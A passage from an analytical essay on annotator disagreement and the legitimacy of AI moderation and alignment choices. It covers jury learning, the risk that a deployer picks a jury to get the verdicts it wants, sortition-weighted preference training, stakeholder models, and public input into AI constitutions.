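Annotators can also disagree when their labels match. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, August 2026) collected verdicts and reasons for 500 short moral scenarios. Three people from a pool of five and several language models judged each scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority's verdict 88% to 89% of the time.

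For some scenarios, people and models could choose several reasons from a list of ten principles, including harm, respect and promise-keeping. The researchers measured the overlap between two parties by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number either chose. If one annotator cites harm and respect and another cites harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is one third. When the parties could choose only one reason, the researchers measured how often two of them chose the same one.

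| Reasons compared | Two people | Two of the three leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles behind duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main reason for judging an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Main reason for judging what someone deserves | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The figures in the last column also include four smaller open models. Machidon and colleagues stress how little people and models overlap, and the lowest figure is 0.235. Two people overlap only slightly more on the same question, at 0.265, so most of the mismatch isn't specific to models.

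People and models differed most clearly on excuses. In one scenario, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two annotators labeled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model labeled it morally wrong, apparently because of the theft. Across all the excuses, people's most common reason was "irrelevant" (38%), and the leading models' was "morally wrong" (57%). The study had only five annotators, all from a similar Central European background, so these percentages may not hold for other people. The researchers caution that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict.

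Differences between people matter most in deciding which disagreements to keep. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88% of the time, often for different reasons. A dataset that keeps every annotator's label would still record the toll-booth case as unanimous, because the labels include only verdicts.

The hidden difference can show up if the driver instead says, "No because I borrowed this car." Someone who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant should reject this one too, since borrowers also pay tolls, but someone who objected only to the theft no longer has that reason and might answer differently. An annotator model trained only on verdicts gets the same label from both people and can't distinguish them until its training data includes other cases where they disagree. If it predicts both of them wrongly on the new case, a jury that includes them may return the wrong verdict with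 apparent confidence.

*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) notes that few datasets contain both disagreement and separate explanations from each annotator, which leaves developers little data for modeling annotators' reasons. The paper describes a model that predicts a particular annotator's label and writes an explanation in that annotator's manner, though for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, not for moral judgments. A predicted juror that gave reasons would be easier to argue with than one that only gave a score. But the model would attribute those reasons to a real person, who may never have held them and would need a way to correct them.

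## Whether the deployer becomes the moral authority

Somebody has to decide which disagreements count. In jury learning that person is the deployer, who states the decision as a list of seats. If a platform wants to give affected people a say, or to keep out a juror who endorses cruelty, the deployer changes the list. The method is therefore open to the charge that it takes moral authority away from the majority of annotators only to give it to whoever fills in the form:

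1. On a contested item, the verdict depends on the jury composition.
2. The deployer sets the composition.
3. No composition is neutral.
4. So the deployer decides the contested items.

Suppose religious jurors would rate a joke about prayer 1.8 on average, other jurors would rate it 0.6, and a platform removes comments that score above 1. If 40% of the country is religious, a twelve-person jury that mirrors the country has five religious jurors, so the joke scores 1.1 and is removed. If only 25% of the platform's users are religious, a jury that mirrors the users has three, so the joke scores 0.9 and stays up. If the jury is split equally between the two groups, the joke is removed. A deployer could call any of these juries neutral, so choosing between them takes a moral judgment. Some choices are still better than others. Most people could explain, for example, why twelve landlords should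 not decide whether landlords may turn away Roma tenants.

### Deciding a case and deciding who decides

Even so, it doesn't follow that a deployer who allocates jury seats becomes the moral authority. A president who appoints a judge chooses who will hear certain cases but not how that judge will rule, and judges have often ruled against the presidents who appointed them. A deployer who allocated seats without knowing how the jurors would vote would be in a similar position.

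But a deployer, unlike a president appointing a judge, can see the verdict before committing to the jury. The trained model always predicts the same rating from a given annotator for a given comment, and the median of 100 juries barely changes from one run to the next, so the power to choose the jurors is close to the power to choose the verdict.

The annotators can't answer for the classifier's verdict on a comment, because they have never seen the comment and may not know that a model of them exists. Gordon and colleagues hold the organisation that deploys a classifier responsible for its decisions. Even if a deployer didn't pick the verdict on a particular comment, she may still owe its author an explanation.

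### Choices that come before the vote

A deployer can only seat jurors who have already labelled data, and because new datasets are expensive, somebody else has usually recruited them. Fleisig and colleagues cite 2016 figures showing that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were disproportionately white and young. Recruiters may also select for opinion. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI once chose labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. A jury drawn from such a pool could have any mix of race and gender and still lean towards the company's view.

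The deployer can also select jurors by a characteristic only if the recruiters recorded it. Gordon told the technology news site VentureBeat that non-parents might be the wrong people to decide what a parenting forum may discuss, and that a forum about Star Wars politics needs a different standard from one about Saudi Arabia. The toxicity dataset records who is a parent, so a deployer could build a jury for the parenting forum. The attributes Gordon's team lists don't include interest in Star Wars or knowledge of Saudi Arabia.

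The wording of the question also affects annotators' answers. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which some annotators said whether an outfit matched a description, and others said whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke the dress code than to say that it matched the description. A platform that removes whatever its jurors call toxic may therefore remove more than it would if it asked the same jurors what to remove.

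The cut-off can matter more than how the seats are allocated. With *b* religious jurors, the joke about prayer scores 0.6 + 0.1*b*, so removing it takes five religious jurors when the cut-off is 1 and ten when it is 1.5. Moving the cut-off by half a point therefore has the same effect as reassigning five seats, and a deployer could do it without changing the jury.

If jury seats depend on the topic, somebody has to define the topics. An editor could file an article about abortion under women's rights, religion or politics, and each choice would reserve seats for different people. Gordon and colleagues also leave open which comments a platform should send to a jury. A deployer who can send awkward comments elsewhere keeps a good deal of power, whoever is on the jury.

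The deployer only partly sets the composition, because the people who collected the data made some of these choices years earlier, knowing nothing about the platform. But a deployer who uses their dataset adopts their choices, even if she hasn't noticed them.

### A jury chosen for its verdicts

Gordon and colleagues illustrate their system with an imaginary deployer, Saanvi, who runs a social network for sharing news. She trains an ordinary classifier to detect personal attacks, but she and many members often disagree with its decisions. She switches to jury learning and tries different juries. She confirms that men are more likely to pass borderline comments, and notices that older people call more comments toxic than 18- to 35-year-olds do. She then builds a jury that she thinks represents the members and their values. In a private test, its decisions start "making a lot more sense to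 her and her community members". She only then invites stakeholders to test juries themselves and agree on one.

Saanvi means well, and her stakeholders could reject her jury. But she judges it both by whether it represents the members and by whether its decisions make sense, and these tests can conflict. If a jury with the members' mix of ages and genders kept removing comments that she considered fair criticism, she could add a few seats for young men until the comments stayed up. Anyone who read the list of seats would see only a jury with slightly more young men than average.

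A deployer who can try many juries can easily find one that agrees with him. Suppose a platform owner cares about ten contested comments, and any given jury has an even chance of agreeing with him on each. If he commits to one jury in advance, it will agree with him on at least eight of the ten about 5% of the time. If he can try 50 juries and keep the best, his chance of getting that much agreement rises to about 94%. Actual juries would share jurors, so their verdicts would be correlated, which would reduce his advantage but not eliminate it.

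People may choose jurors for their expected verdicts even without previewing those verdicts. When the 16 moderators in the jury learning study explained how they had allocated jury seats, three mentioned how likely they thought a group was to share other groups' judgments that a comment was toxic. Six expected their jury to call more comments toxic than the existing algorithm did.

A fixed jury limits what the deployer can do. Suppose religious jurors would rate a second comment, about a bishop, 1.6 and the others would rate it 0.4. Removing this comment takes at least seven religious jurors and removing the joke about prayer takes at least five, so no mix of the two groups removes the comment and keeps the joke. Reserving seats for each topic or picking jurors individually loosens this limit. With a separate jury for every comment, a deployer could decide almost every contested case.

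Previewing a jury's verdicts can help a deployer discover that a sensible list of seats lets through serious abuse, perhaps because the model predicts some jurors badly. But if she rejects a jury because its verdicts seem wrong to her, she is applying her own standard, and she can't then treat the next jury's agreement with her as independent support for that standard. She could write down her reasons for choosing the seats before the preview and publish the juries she rejected, so that outsiders could judge how much her search shaped the result.

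### The case for choosing openly

Gordon and colleagues don't deny that the deployer makes a moral choice, and they consider practitioners responsible for deciding explicitly whose voices a classifier reflects. They argue that somebody makes this choice under any method. A company that trains on majority labels also has a jury, made up of whichever annotators took the job. If choosing a jury's composition makes someone a moral authority, then the people who assembled the ordinary dataset were moral authorities too, and the classifier's users had no way of knowing it.

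Critics can also dispute an explicit choice. Gordon and colleagues imagine an activist who wonders whether an AI system removed her posts because its annotators had different political views. She can't find out with an ordinary classifier, but if the deployer published the jury's composition, she could see how the seats were divided and argue for a different mix.

Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish their jury compositions and let anyone try other juries through the interface. They compare the arguments that would follow to a Batson challenge, named after a 1986 US Supreme Court case. In such a challenge, one side in a trial objects that the other has removed jurors on forbidden grounds, such as race. Lawyers can normally remove some jurors without explanation, but they have to give a reason if the objecting side presents enough initial evidence of discrimination.

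Gordon and colleagues claim to offer procedural justice, a sound way of reaching decisions, rather than fair outcomes. They argue that selecting people to decide is often better than learning from a large, somewhat random dataset and correcting the model's decisions afterwards. Their position is strong on contested items, where nobody can check an outcome against a correct answer.

However, a fair procedure usually stops the person who designs it from controlling the result. When two children share a cake, for example, one cuts it and the other picks the first slice. A deployer who composes the jury and previews its verdicts does both. A Batson challenge works because a judge who belongs to neither side rules on it, whereas a platform would be ruling on complaints about its own jury. The comparison is also awkward because Batson forbids lawyers to remove jurors because of their race, while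 jury learning lets deployers assign seats by race.

The defence therefore succeeds against majority vote, since it is better to choose openly whose judgments count than to hide that choice. It doesn't show that the deployer should be the one to choose.

### What the researchers concede

Gordon and colleagues call jury learning meaningful progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". They accept that a practitioner could deliberately exclude a relevant group or unintentionally include a harmful voice, and that racist jurors would produce a racist model. They respond that social scientists already have effective ways to recruit and train people, which can help a practitioner get the jury she wants. These methods do nothing to stop a deployer who wants a bad jury.

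"Jury Learning" also says that the method is unlikely to reorder existing power structures dramatically, even if juries become more diverse. It aims only to make decisions about power explicit. Whoever controlled moderation before would still control it, but would see the options more clearly.

Gordon and colleagues also worry that platforms could use juries to avoid blame. A platform could justify removing a comment by saying that a diverse jury had found it toxic, even though the platform had chosen the jurors, the cut-off and the comments to send them. The deployer would then have the authority that the critics describe while appearing to have none. Gordon and colleagues attribute this risk to their design not specifying who operates the tool or how a platform should weigh a jury's verdict against other evidence, such as a moderator's opinion.

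### When publication limits the deployer

Publishing a list of seats limits a deployer only if outsiders know enough to object and have some power over the deployer. To know enough, they need the cut-off, the original question and the rules for topic seats as well as the list. They have that power if, for example, members can leave for another site or a regulator can impose a fine.

| | What outsiders can find out | What the deployer must do to change whose judgments count |
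|---|---|---|
| Published jury | The seats and, with an open interface, what other juries would decide | Edit the list, which others may notice |
| Private jury | Only the verdicts | Edit the list, which nobody outside will notice |
| Ordinary dataset with good documentation | Who labelled the data and under what instructions | Usually collect new labels |
| Ordinary dataset without documentation | Only the verdicts | Usually collect new labels |

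An ordinary dataset can be fairly open too. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that its makers report how they selected and filtered annotators, how many items each person labelled and why they discarded any data. A platform that follows this advice and trains on majority labels tells the public more than one that keeps its jury secret.

The private jury is the most worrying of these arrangements. It gives the deployer much finer control than an ordinary dataset does, but tells outsiders no more. Gordon and colleagues list as an advantage that a deployer can adjust a jury without paying for new labels. This helps a deployer who finds that her classifier ignores women, but it is just as useful to one who wants to protect an advertiser. Majority labels may be arbitrary, but usually nobody picked the annotators to produce a particular verdict.

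Full publication might also let someone identify the jurors, if an open interface shows how individual annotators would vote along with their race, religion or sexual orientation. Gordon and colleagues describe the balance between jurors' privacy and public accountability as an open problem. A deployer can safely publish the number of seats for each group, but outsiders would need more detail to check whether the model predicts a small group's members accurately.

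### How much the annotators decide

Annotators also have some power. Buyl and colleagues study their discretion, the latitude to decide which of two responses is better. In one example, a user tells a chatbot about tiredness and trouble concentrating. One response urges a visit to the doctor and mentions a possible brain tumour, a second recommends the doctor in a soothing tone, and a third says the user is certainly healthy and should relax. An annotator who cares most about calming patients will choose differently from one who cares most about accuracy, and the label doesn't record the reason.

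Buyl and colleagues measured discretion in two public datasets of human preferences, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. They had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair better fitted each of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. They counted the principles as in consensus when at least one favoured a response and none favoured the other. Annotators chose against that consensus 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data and 14.4% of the time in the Peking data.

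Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and compare the process to a kangaroo court. That seems too harsh, since Anthropic had largely let its workers rely on their own intuitions, and the 21 principles come from a later project. A "consensus" may also consist of only one principle, as GPT-4o interprets it. An annotator who chose the other response may have been careless or noticed something that isn't on the list. The figures are better evidence that human labels and a written list of principles can produce quite different models.

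Training can change the priorities again. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each one prevailed in a conflict, then measured the share of pairs that a model ordered differently from the annotators. A random order would differ on about half the pairs. Two scoring models that they trained on the Anthropic data differed on 14% and 21%. The two language models that they then trained with those scoring models differed on 71% and 44%, slightly more than before this training. The language models were small and may simply have been bad at comparing responses when asked, but the experiment provides no evidence that they learned the annotators' priorities.

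A deployer has less control over the reasons behind a verdict than a list of jury seats suggests. She can choose twelve people but not the priorities they applied when they labelled the data, and the model may not preserve those priorities. She can largely avoid this problem by previewing the verdicts and choosing a jury by its results, without knowing its reasons, an option the annotators don't have.

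### Taking part without having a say

Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned against "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), two years before jury learning appeared. They distinguish three ways of taking part in machine learning. In participation as work, people supply data or labour, often without consent or pay. In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views during a short project. Participation as justice requires a lasting partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) adds that the community in such a partnership helps decide whether to build the model at all.

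The annotators behind a predicted jury take part only as workers, and platforms they have never heard of may now use models of them to predict their votes. *Power to the People?* (2022) states a minimum condition that these annotators don't meet: "To participate, requires knowing that one is participating." Sloane and colleagues recommend consent, a way to opt out and compensation. Under those terms, an annotator who disliked a platform's rules could refuse to let it use a model of her.

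Saanvi's stakeholders are in a better position because they test juries and agree on one. But if she can overrule them, she has only consulted them. Sloane and colleagues describe how participation workshops can become a performance when cities require them for planning approval, and experts hold the meeting but ignore what people ask for. *Power to the People?* describes how large American companies adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s, which improved their products but was very unlikely to empower the people who took part.

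Sloane and colleagues go further and write that genuinely just machine-learning products appear impossible, given the capitalist logic of the industry. They give no test by which a particular product could prove them wrong. It is more useful to ask which decisions a jury's participants can block. The annotators can't block any, but stakeholders who can veto a jury's composition share the authority that the critics attribute to the deployer alone.

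### Choosing principles instead of jurors

A developer can also write down its principles instead of using jurors. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and why. They call the document, which Anthropic uses in training, the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. When Anthropic, its business customers and users disagree about safety, the company's official decision-making processes get "the final say". They also admit that their approach is "not fully neutral" between ethical positions.

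This is more candid than using a jury in one respect, because Anthropic can't claim that a diverse panel chose the values. It also gives readers a standard for judging the model's answers, since, as Anthropic explains, publication lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended. If Claude lies to a user, the user can point to the passages on honesty. Someone whose comment a predicted jury has removed can argue that the model mispredicted the jurors or that the deployer chose the wrong ones, but she can't argue that the verdict violates a stated principle, because it comes with none.

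A jury brings in judgments from outside the company. Anthropic consulted outside experts on its constitution but decided for itself what to do with their advice. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri writes that Anthropic tried something more democratic in 2023, when it invited about a thousand Americans to contribute principles. Their constitution overlapped with the company's by roughly 50%. Abiri calls this 50% divergence and criticizes the 2026 constitution for not mentioning the experiment. The figure doesn't mean that the public rejected half of Anthropic's principles, since a principle can be missing from one list without contradicting anything on it.

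Abiri's main objection is that publishing a document doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it governs, and this applies equally to a published jury. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, note that no independent body settles disputes about what an AI constitution means. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, also warns in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that users may end up with nothing if they have no recourse when a company falls short of its aims. McMullan and Frazier think American law probably allows the government to make developers publish their constitutions, but not to dictate the values in them. The same reasoning might support a duty to publish jury compositions, since the number of seats and the cut-off are plain facts.

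Written principles also leave contested cases open. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that annotators must interpret broad principles and decide which takes priority in a borderline case. A principle of respecting privacy doesn't settle whether suspicion of an affair excuses the man who read his partner's messages. Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating good judgment in the model to giving it strict rules, so the model has to settle many such cases itself.

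Anthropic's constitution contains a test of legitimate power that is useful for both methods. It has three parts: whether the person gained power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether that power is subject to meaningful checks such as courts or a free press, and whether the person uses it openly. Anthropic had far larger powers in mind, such as control of a government, but the test also suits a platform's jury well. A deployer who publishes the jury meets the standard for openness, but she is still not accountable if nobody outside the company can make her change it. Anthropic's final say over Claude has the same problem wherever no law or outside body constrains it.

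## Choosing the jury by lottery, stakeholders or deliberation

A deployer who picks the jurors and previews their verdicts can usually get the verdicts she wants. One way to limit this is to choose jurors by lottery, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. Political scientists call this sortition. Because volunteers rarely resemble the public, the organisers usually set quotas, such as half women, and choose at random among the possible panels that meet them.

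*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies sortition to the raters in preference training. The method changes only whose comparisons train the chatbot and how much each person's comparisons count, without predicting anyone's judgments.

### How the lottery works

Suppose eight men and two women volunteer for a panel of four that must include two women. Both women are certain to be selected, and two of the eight men fill the remaining seats. A lottery could meet the quota and still pick the same two men every time, leaving the other six with no chance. Sana and colleagues use the LEXIMIN algorithm, which makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. In this example, it gives each man a 25% chance.

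The researchers used these probabilities in two ways. Their "hard panel" trains the model only on the comparisons of one panel drawn by the lottery. Their "soft panel" keeps everyone's comparisons and weights each rater by the probability of selection. If *L*ᵢ is the model's average loss on rater *i*'s comparisons and a panel *S* has *k* members, the loss on that panel is

L(*S*) = (1/*k*) Σ *L*ᵢ

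where the sum runs over the panel's members. Over many draws, rater *i* sits on a share πᵢ of the panels and adds nothing to the rest. The expected loss is therefore

(1/*k*) Σ πᵢ*L*ᵢ

where the sum now runs over the whole pool. Because the probabilities add up to *k*, this is exactly the average that the soft panel uses.

Suppose a model in the example has a loss of 0.9 on each woman's comparisons and 0.5 on each man's. Its average loss is 0.7 on any panel, (2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5)/4, and also on the weighted pool, (2 × 1 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.25 × 0.5)/4. On the unweighted pool it is 0.58, because men make up four fifths of that pool.

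The proof compares losses for one fixed model. A model trained on a single panel may still differ considerably from one trained on the weighted pool, because any one draw can be unusual. If two of the eight men hold a view that the other six reject, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of men include neither of them, so their view is missing from about 54% of panels. The soft panel always gives those two men a small weight.

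Quotas also leave gaps. Sana and colleagues set them for one attribute at a time, so a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of people over 60 but no women over 60.

A lottery adds little when a model predicts the jurors' votes. Jury learning already fills each seat at random and takes the median of 100 juries, which removes most of the variation from the draw. Quotas that the deployer didn't set, such as census shares, would limit her more than a lottery would, provided she couldn't change them after previewing the results.

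### A panel of 145 raters

To test the method, Sana and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from several countries talk to chatbots, score the replies and report their backgrounds. They used American census and survey figures to set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each group's share of the panel to differ from its target by up to a tenth. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

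They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using DPO, and evaluated them against a 75-clause constitution to which about 1,000 Americans had contributed. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers by how well they fitted the clause. It did this ranking five times per question, for a total of 15,000 rankings. The table shows the results for the largest model.

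| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Rivals beaten, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel drawn by lottery (hard panel) | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own sample representing the US | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted by selection probability (soft panel) | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.49 |

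In direct comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the model trained on the unweighted pool 61.8% of the time, and the soft panel's model beat it 52.0% of the time. The order was the same at every model size, and the soft panel's lead over the unweighted pool grew from 0.038 for the smallest model to 0.076 for the largest. Six methods of combining the rankings also gave the same order, but all six used the same rankings from the same judge.

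Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters bring a model closer to the public's values. The soft panel's results modestly support this. The hard panel's larger lead is harder to credit to representation, because both panels have the same expected loss and demographic weighting can't explain the 0.45 gap between them. The gap might come from luck, since the researchers trained on only one draw, or from repetition. Every model took the same number of training steps, so the hard panel's model saw each comparison about 20 times, while the full pool's model saw each one twice. When the researchers shortened the hard panel's training, the models ranked in the same order, but the hard panel's model still saw each comparison about 12 times.

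The soft panel's small lead may also come from correcting for the number of comparisons each rater made, since raters who made more comparisons count for more in the unweighted pool. Testing several random panels of 145 people, drawn without quotas, would show how much the quotas contribute.

The panel also followed demographic quotas for the United States, but many of its members took part from other countries. Of the 145 members, 56 took part from the United States, 27 from the United Kingdom, and most of the rest from elsewhere. A married Protestant pensioner in Leeds could fill a seat meant for an American with the same traits. Sana and colleagues call this a practical compromise, since too few Americans were available to meet all the quotas.

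Whether the compromise matters depends on what representation is for. If the aim is to estimate what Americans think, the pensioner from Leeds may be an adequate substitute on questions about politeness but a poor one on questions about guns. If the aim is to give Americans a say in a system that governs them, she can't take their place, even if her answers are similar to theirs. The quotas also leave out political affiliation and region. Demographic profiles are weak predictors of how annotators label ordinary texts, so a panel can match a country on seven attributes and still differ from it in moral outlook.

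### Stakeholders who build their own models

A lottery gives everyone in a group the same chance of a seat. Another approach is to ask each person involved in a decision to help build a model of their own views. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did this in *WeBuildAI* with a nonprofit that distributes donated food. Participants compared pairs of options, and the system learned a model of each person's preferences. According to Gordon and colleagues, each model then supplies one vote in every decision. Feffer and colleagues report that the votes are rankings, which the system combines by Borda count.

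These participants know that a model will vote on their behalf and what it will vote on, unlike the annotators behind a predicted jury. A participant whose model keeps voting to send food to the nearest pantry can notice the mistake and object.

The approach suits decisions that recur in the same form. A delivery might depend on distance, need and the date of the last donation, and a person can say how much each should count. Nobody could write such a short list for judging abusive comments. Somebody also has to choose the factors, decide who counts as a stakeholder and pick the voting rule. Participants in a small charity can argue about those choices with the people who made them, but this is much harder on a platform with millions of users.

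One vote per person may also seem wrong when some people have far more to lose. Suppose 90 ordinary readers would rate a comment 0.6 on average, the ten people it targets would rate it 1.8, and the platform removes anything above 1. With equal votes the average is 0.72 and the comment stays up. If each target's rating counts *w* times, the average is

(90 × 0.6 + 10*w* × 1.8) / (90 + 10*w*)

which passes 1 when *w* is above 4.5. With a weight of 4 the comment stays up, and with a weight of 5 it comes down. Hardly anyone could explain why being the target of abuse is worth five votes and not four, yet whoever picks the number decides the case.

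Asking people to report their own stakes would encourage them to exaggerate. Participants could instead vote on how much each group should count, but somebody would first have to decide how much each group counts in that vote.

### Talking before labelling

Lotteries and weights change who labels the data, but people still label alone. Feffer and colleagues hope researchers will go beyond better formulas for combining preferences and help the people concerned discuss their disagreements. They cite work by Landemore and Page and by Pierson, who argue that discussion and voting together can lead to better outcomes than voting by itself.

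Some crowdsourcing researchers already have annotators discuss their answers, usually to get them to agree on one label. Gordon and colleagues doubt that this works for questions such as what counts as harassment, where they expect much of the disagreement to remain after any discussion. Discussion could instead be used to find out which disagreements remain. Five annotators could label the story about the man who read his partner's messages, explain their answers to one another and then label it again in private. If one of them had missed the word "secretly", her label would probably change. If two still excused him after hearing the others, their dissent would be better evidence of a difference in values than the original 3–2 split.

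A unanimous second vote would be harder to interpret, because the dissenters may have heard a good argument or given in to a confident colleague. Groups can also move towards a more extreme version of the view most members held at the start, an effect called group polarisation. Keeping both rounds of labels would at least let a researcher see who changed their labels and in which direction.

Deliberation takes too much time to use on whole datasets. If five people spent five minutes discussing each of the 107,620 comments in jury learning's toxicity data, the work would take about 45,000 hours of annotators' time. A developer could have annotators discuss and relabel a few hundred contested items, then train annotator models on the new labels. Those models would predict more considered judgments, but they still couldn't predict what points people would raise when discussing a new comment.

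Discussing the rules takes less work than discussing each item, because one decision about a rule covers many items. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman describe citizen juries in which people without technical training work through conflicts of values in the design of AI systems. Such a jury could set the quotas or the cut-off for a predicted jury. The organisers would still choose which conflicts the jurors discuss and what they read beforehand.

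### Asking the public for principles

AI companies have run larger exercises with less discussion. Anthropic held one in 2023, which produced the constitution that Sana and colleagues used as a yardstick. The participants, who were broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them online. Each person cast about 38 votes on average, so most judged only a small part of the list. Voting on strangers' statements is closer to answering a survey than to deliberating, though Sana and colleagues call the process deliberative.

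In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's. The public's model showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. The experiment did not lead Anthropic to replace its own constitution, but the company did take a principle about respect for disabled people from the public's version when it trained Claude 3 in 2024.

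In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it intends. It found broad agreement and revised some passages that people disagreed with. The revisions directly changed only the document, so any change in a model depended on later training.

Both companies kept the power to decide which principles to adopt, so a principle that 90% of participants supported would have had no more formal force than one that a single employee suggested.

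### Which juries people accept

A procedure that takes power from the deployer might also make users more willing to accept verdicts they dislike. Researchers call this willingness perceived legitimacy. It is different from deserving to be obeyed, because people can accept a bad institution or reject a good one.

Gordon and colleagues suggest that a jury offers legitimacy in a fully algorithmic system too. They asked moderators and ordinary platform users how willing they would be to defer to a jury algorithm and to a conventional one. They report the results in the supplementary materials and base their main claims on other evidence. Participants in such a survey judge a description of a system on an imaginary platform, so even a strong preference would reveal little about how they would react if the system removed their own posts.

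A second paper from 2022, *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* by Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, is less favorable to juries. The researchers showed 93 American Facebook users decisions about nine divisive posts and told them that a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had made each one. The researchers had actually assigned both the decision and its supposed maker at random. Participants answered five questions, about trust and fairness among other things, for a total score between 5 and 25.

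Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries, which the researchers had expected to score highest, and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. Experts' lead of about one point over contractors was not statistically significant. Of the 24 people who named juries as the least trustworthy option, 13 said that jurors would apply their own beliefs, which is what jurors are meant to do in jury learning.

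Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered far more than who had made it. Moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement raised the total by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the gap between experts and algorithms. This suggests that a fair procedure may not settle contested items, because somebody always dislikes the result.

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to imagine disagreeing with a decision about misleading content, and then to rate the body that made it on a scale from 1 to 7.

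| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 30 nationally representative laypeople who passed a knowledge test and discuss the case | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
| Three politically balanced laypeople, without test or discussion | 3.61 |
| Three nationally representative laypeople, without test or discussion | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform, without test or discussion | 3.15 |
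| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

Respondents rated the head of the company about the same as a coin flip. They also preferred a representative jury to one drawn from the platform's users, which favours choosing jurors by lottery with quotas set from outside the platform. Increasing the jury from three to 30 people helped, but increasing it to 3,000 brought no further improvement. Republicans preferred the best lay juries to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts.

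Martel and colleagues studied misleading content, where experts may know the answer. They didn't test moral questions, such as whether a joke about prayer goes too far, and experts could have less of an advantage there.

Neither study covered predicted juries. A predicted jury can be as representative as the dataset allows, but its jurors don't deliberate, and an algorithm produces their votes. People might give it the credit they give to a representative jury, or they might treat it as just an algorithm.

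### Who chooses the choosers

Every procedure for taking the jury out of the deployer's hands leaves somebody else with a choice to make.

| Procedure | What the deployer gives up | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery with quotas | Which people sit on the panel | The population, the attributes and where to recruit |
| Stakeholders' own models | How each participant's model votes | Who is a stakeholder and which factors count |
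| Weighting by stake | Equal influence for everyone | How many votes a stake is worth |
| Discussion before labelling | Judgments made in isolation | The agenda, the reading and who leads the discussion |
| Public input on principles | Writing every principle alone | Which proposals to adopt |

If a jury has authority only when a legitimate body has set its composition, a critic can object that another legitimate body must have set up that body, and so on without end. On this view, a lottery removes the arbitrary choice of jurors, but the choice of quotas is still arbitrary.

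The argument is too strong, because it would also deny courts and parliaments their authority. Each parliament is elected under laws passed by earlier ones, and nobody can trace these back to a first election whose rules were beyond dispute. People accept parliaments anyway, partly because they can vote members out, challenge laws in court and change the electoral rules. An institution can earn authority from the way it works now, even if its origins were arbitrary. A platform's members could likewise inherit quotas that an engineer made up and, in a meaningful sense, make those quotas their own, if they had the power to change them and used it.

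People can also continue to accept an institution after a decision they bitterly oppose. Pan and colleagues recall that when the US Supreme Court decided the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*, people complied quickly and the court's standing did not measurably fall. The court could draw on goodwill from earlier decades, which a new jury on a social network would lack. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that users would judge such a jury largely by whether they liked its latest decision.

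This reply to the regress works only where the institution can overrule the company. Meta's Oversight Board had only part of that power at the time of Pan and colleagues' study, since it decided individual cases but could only recommend changes to the platform's policies. Pan and colleagues propose that an independent panel of experts draft the guidelines and hear appeals in the most controversial cases. Applied to a predicted jury, their proposal would let an outside panel set the quotas and the cut-off, and the deployer would have to accept the verdicts.

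It would still be unclear whom the jury should represent. A company that let the public vote on the quotas would first have to decide who counts as the public, because a vote can't settle who is entitled to take part in it. States can mostly rely on existing borders and citizenship, and a parenting forum has a list of members. A chatbot with users in most countries has neither, and its answers also affect people who never use it. Sana and colleagues chose American adults as their population and then filled most of the seats with people from elsewhere.
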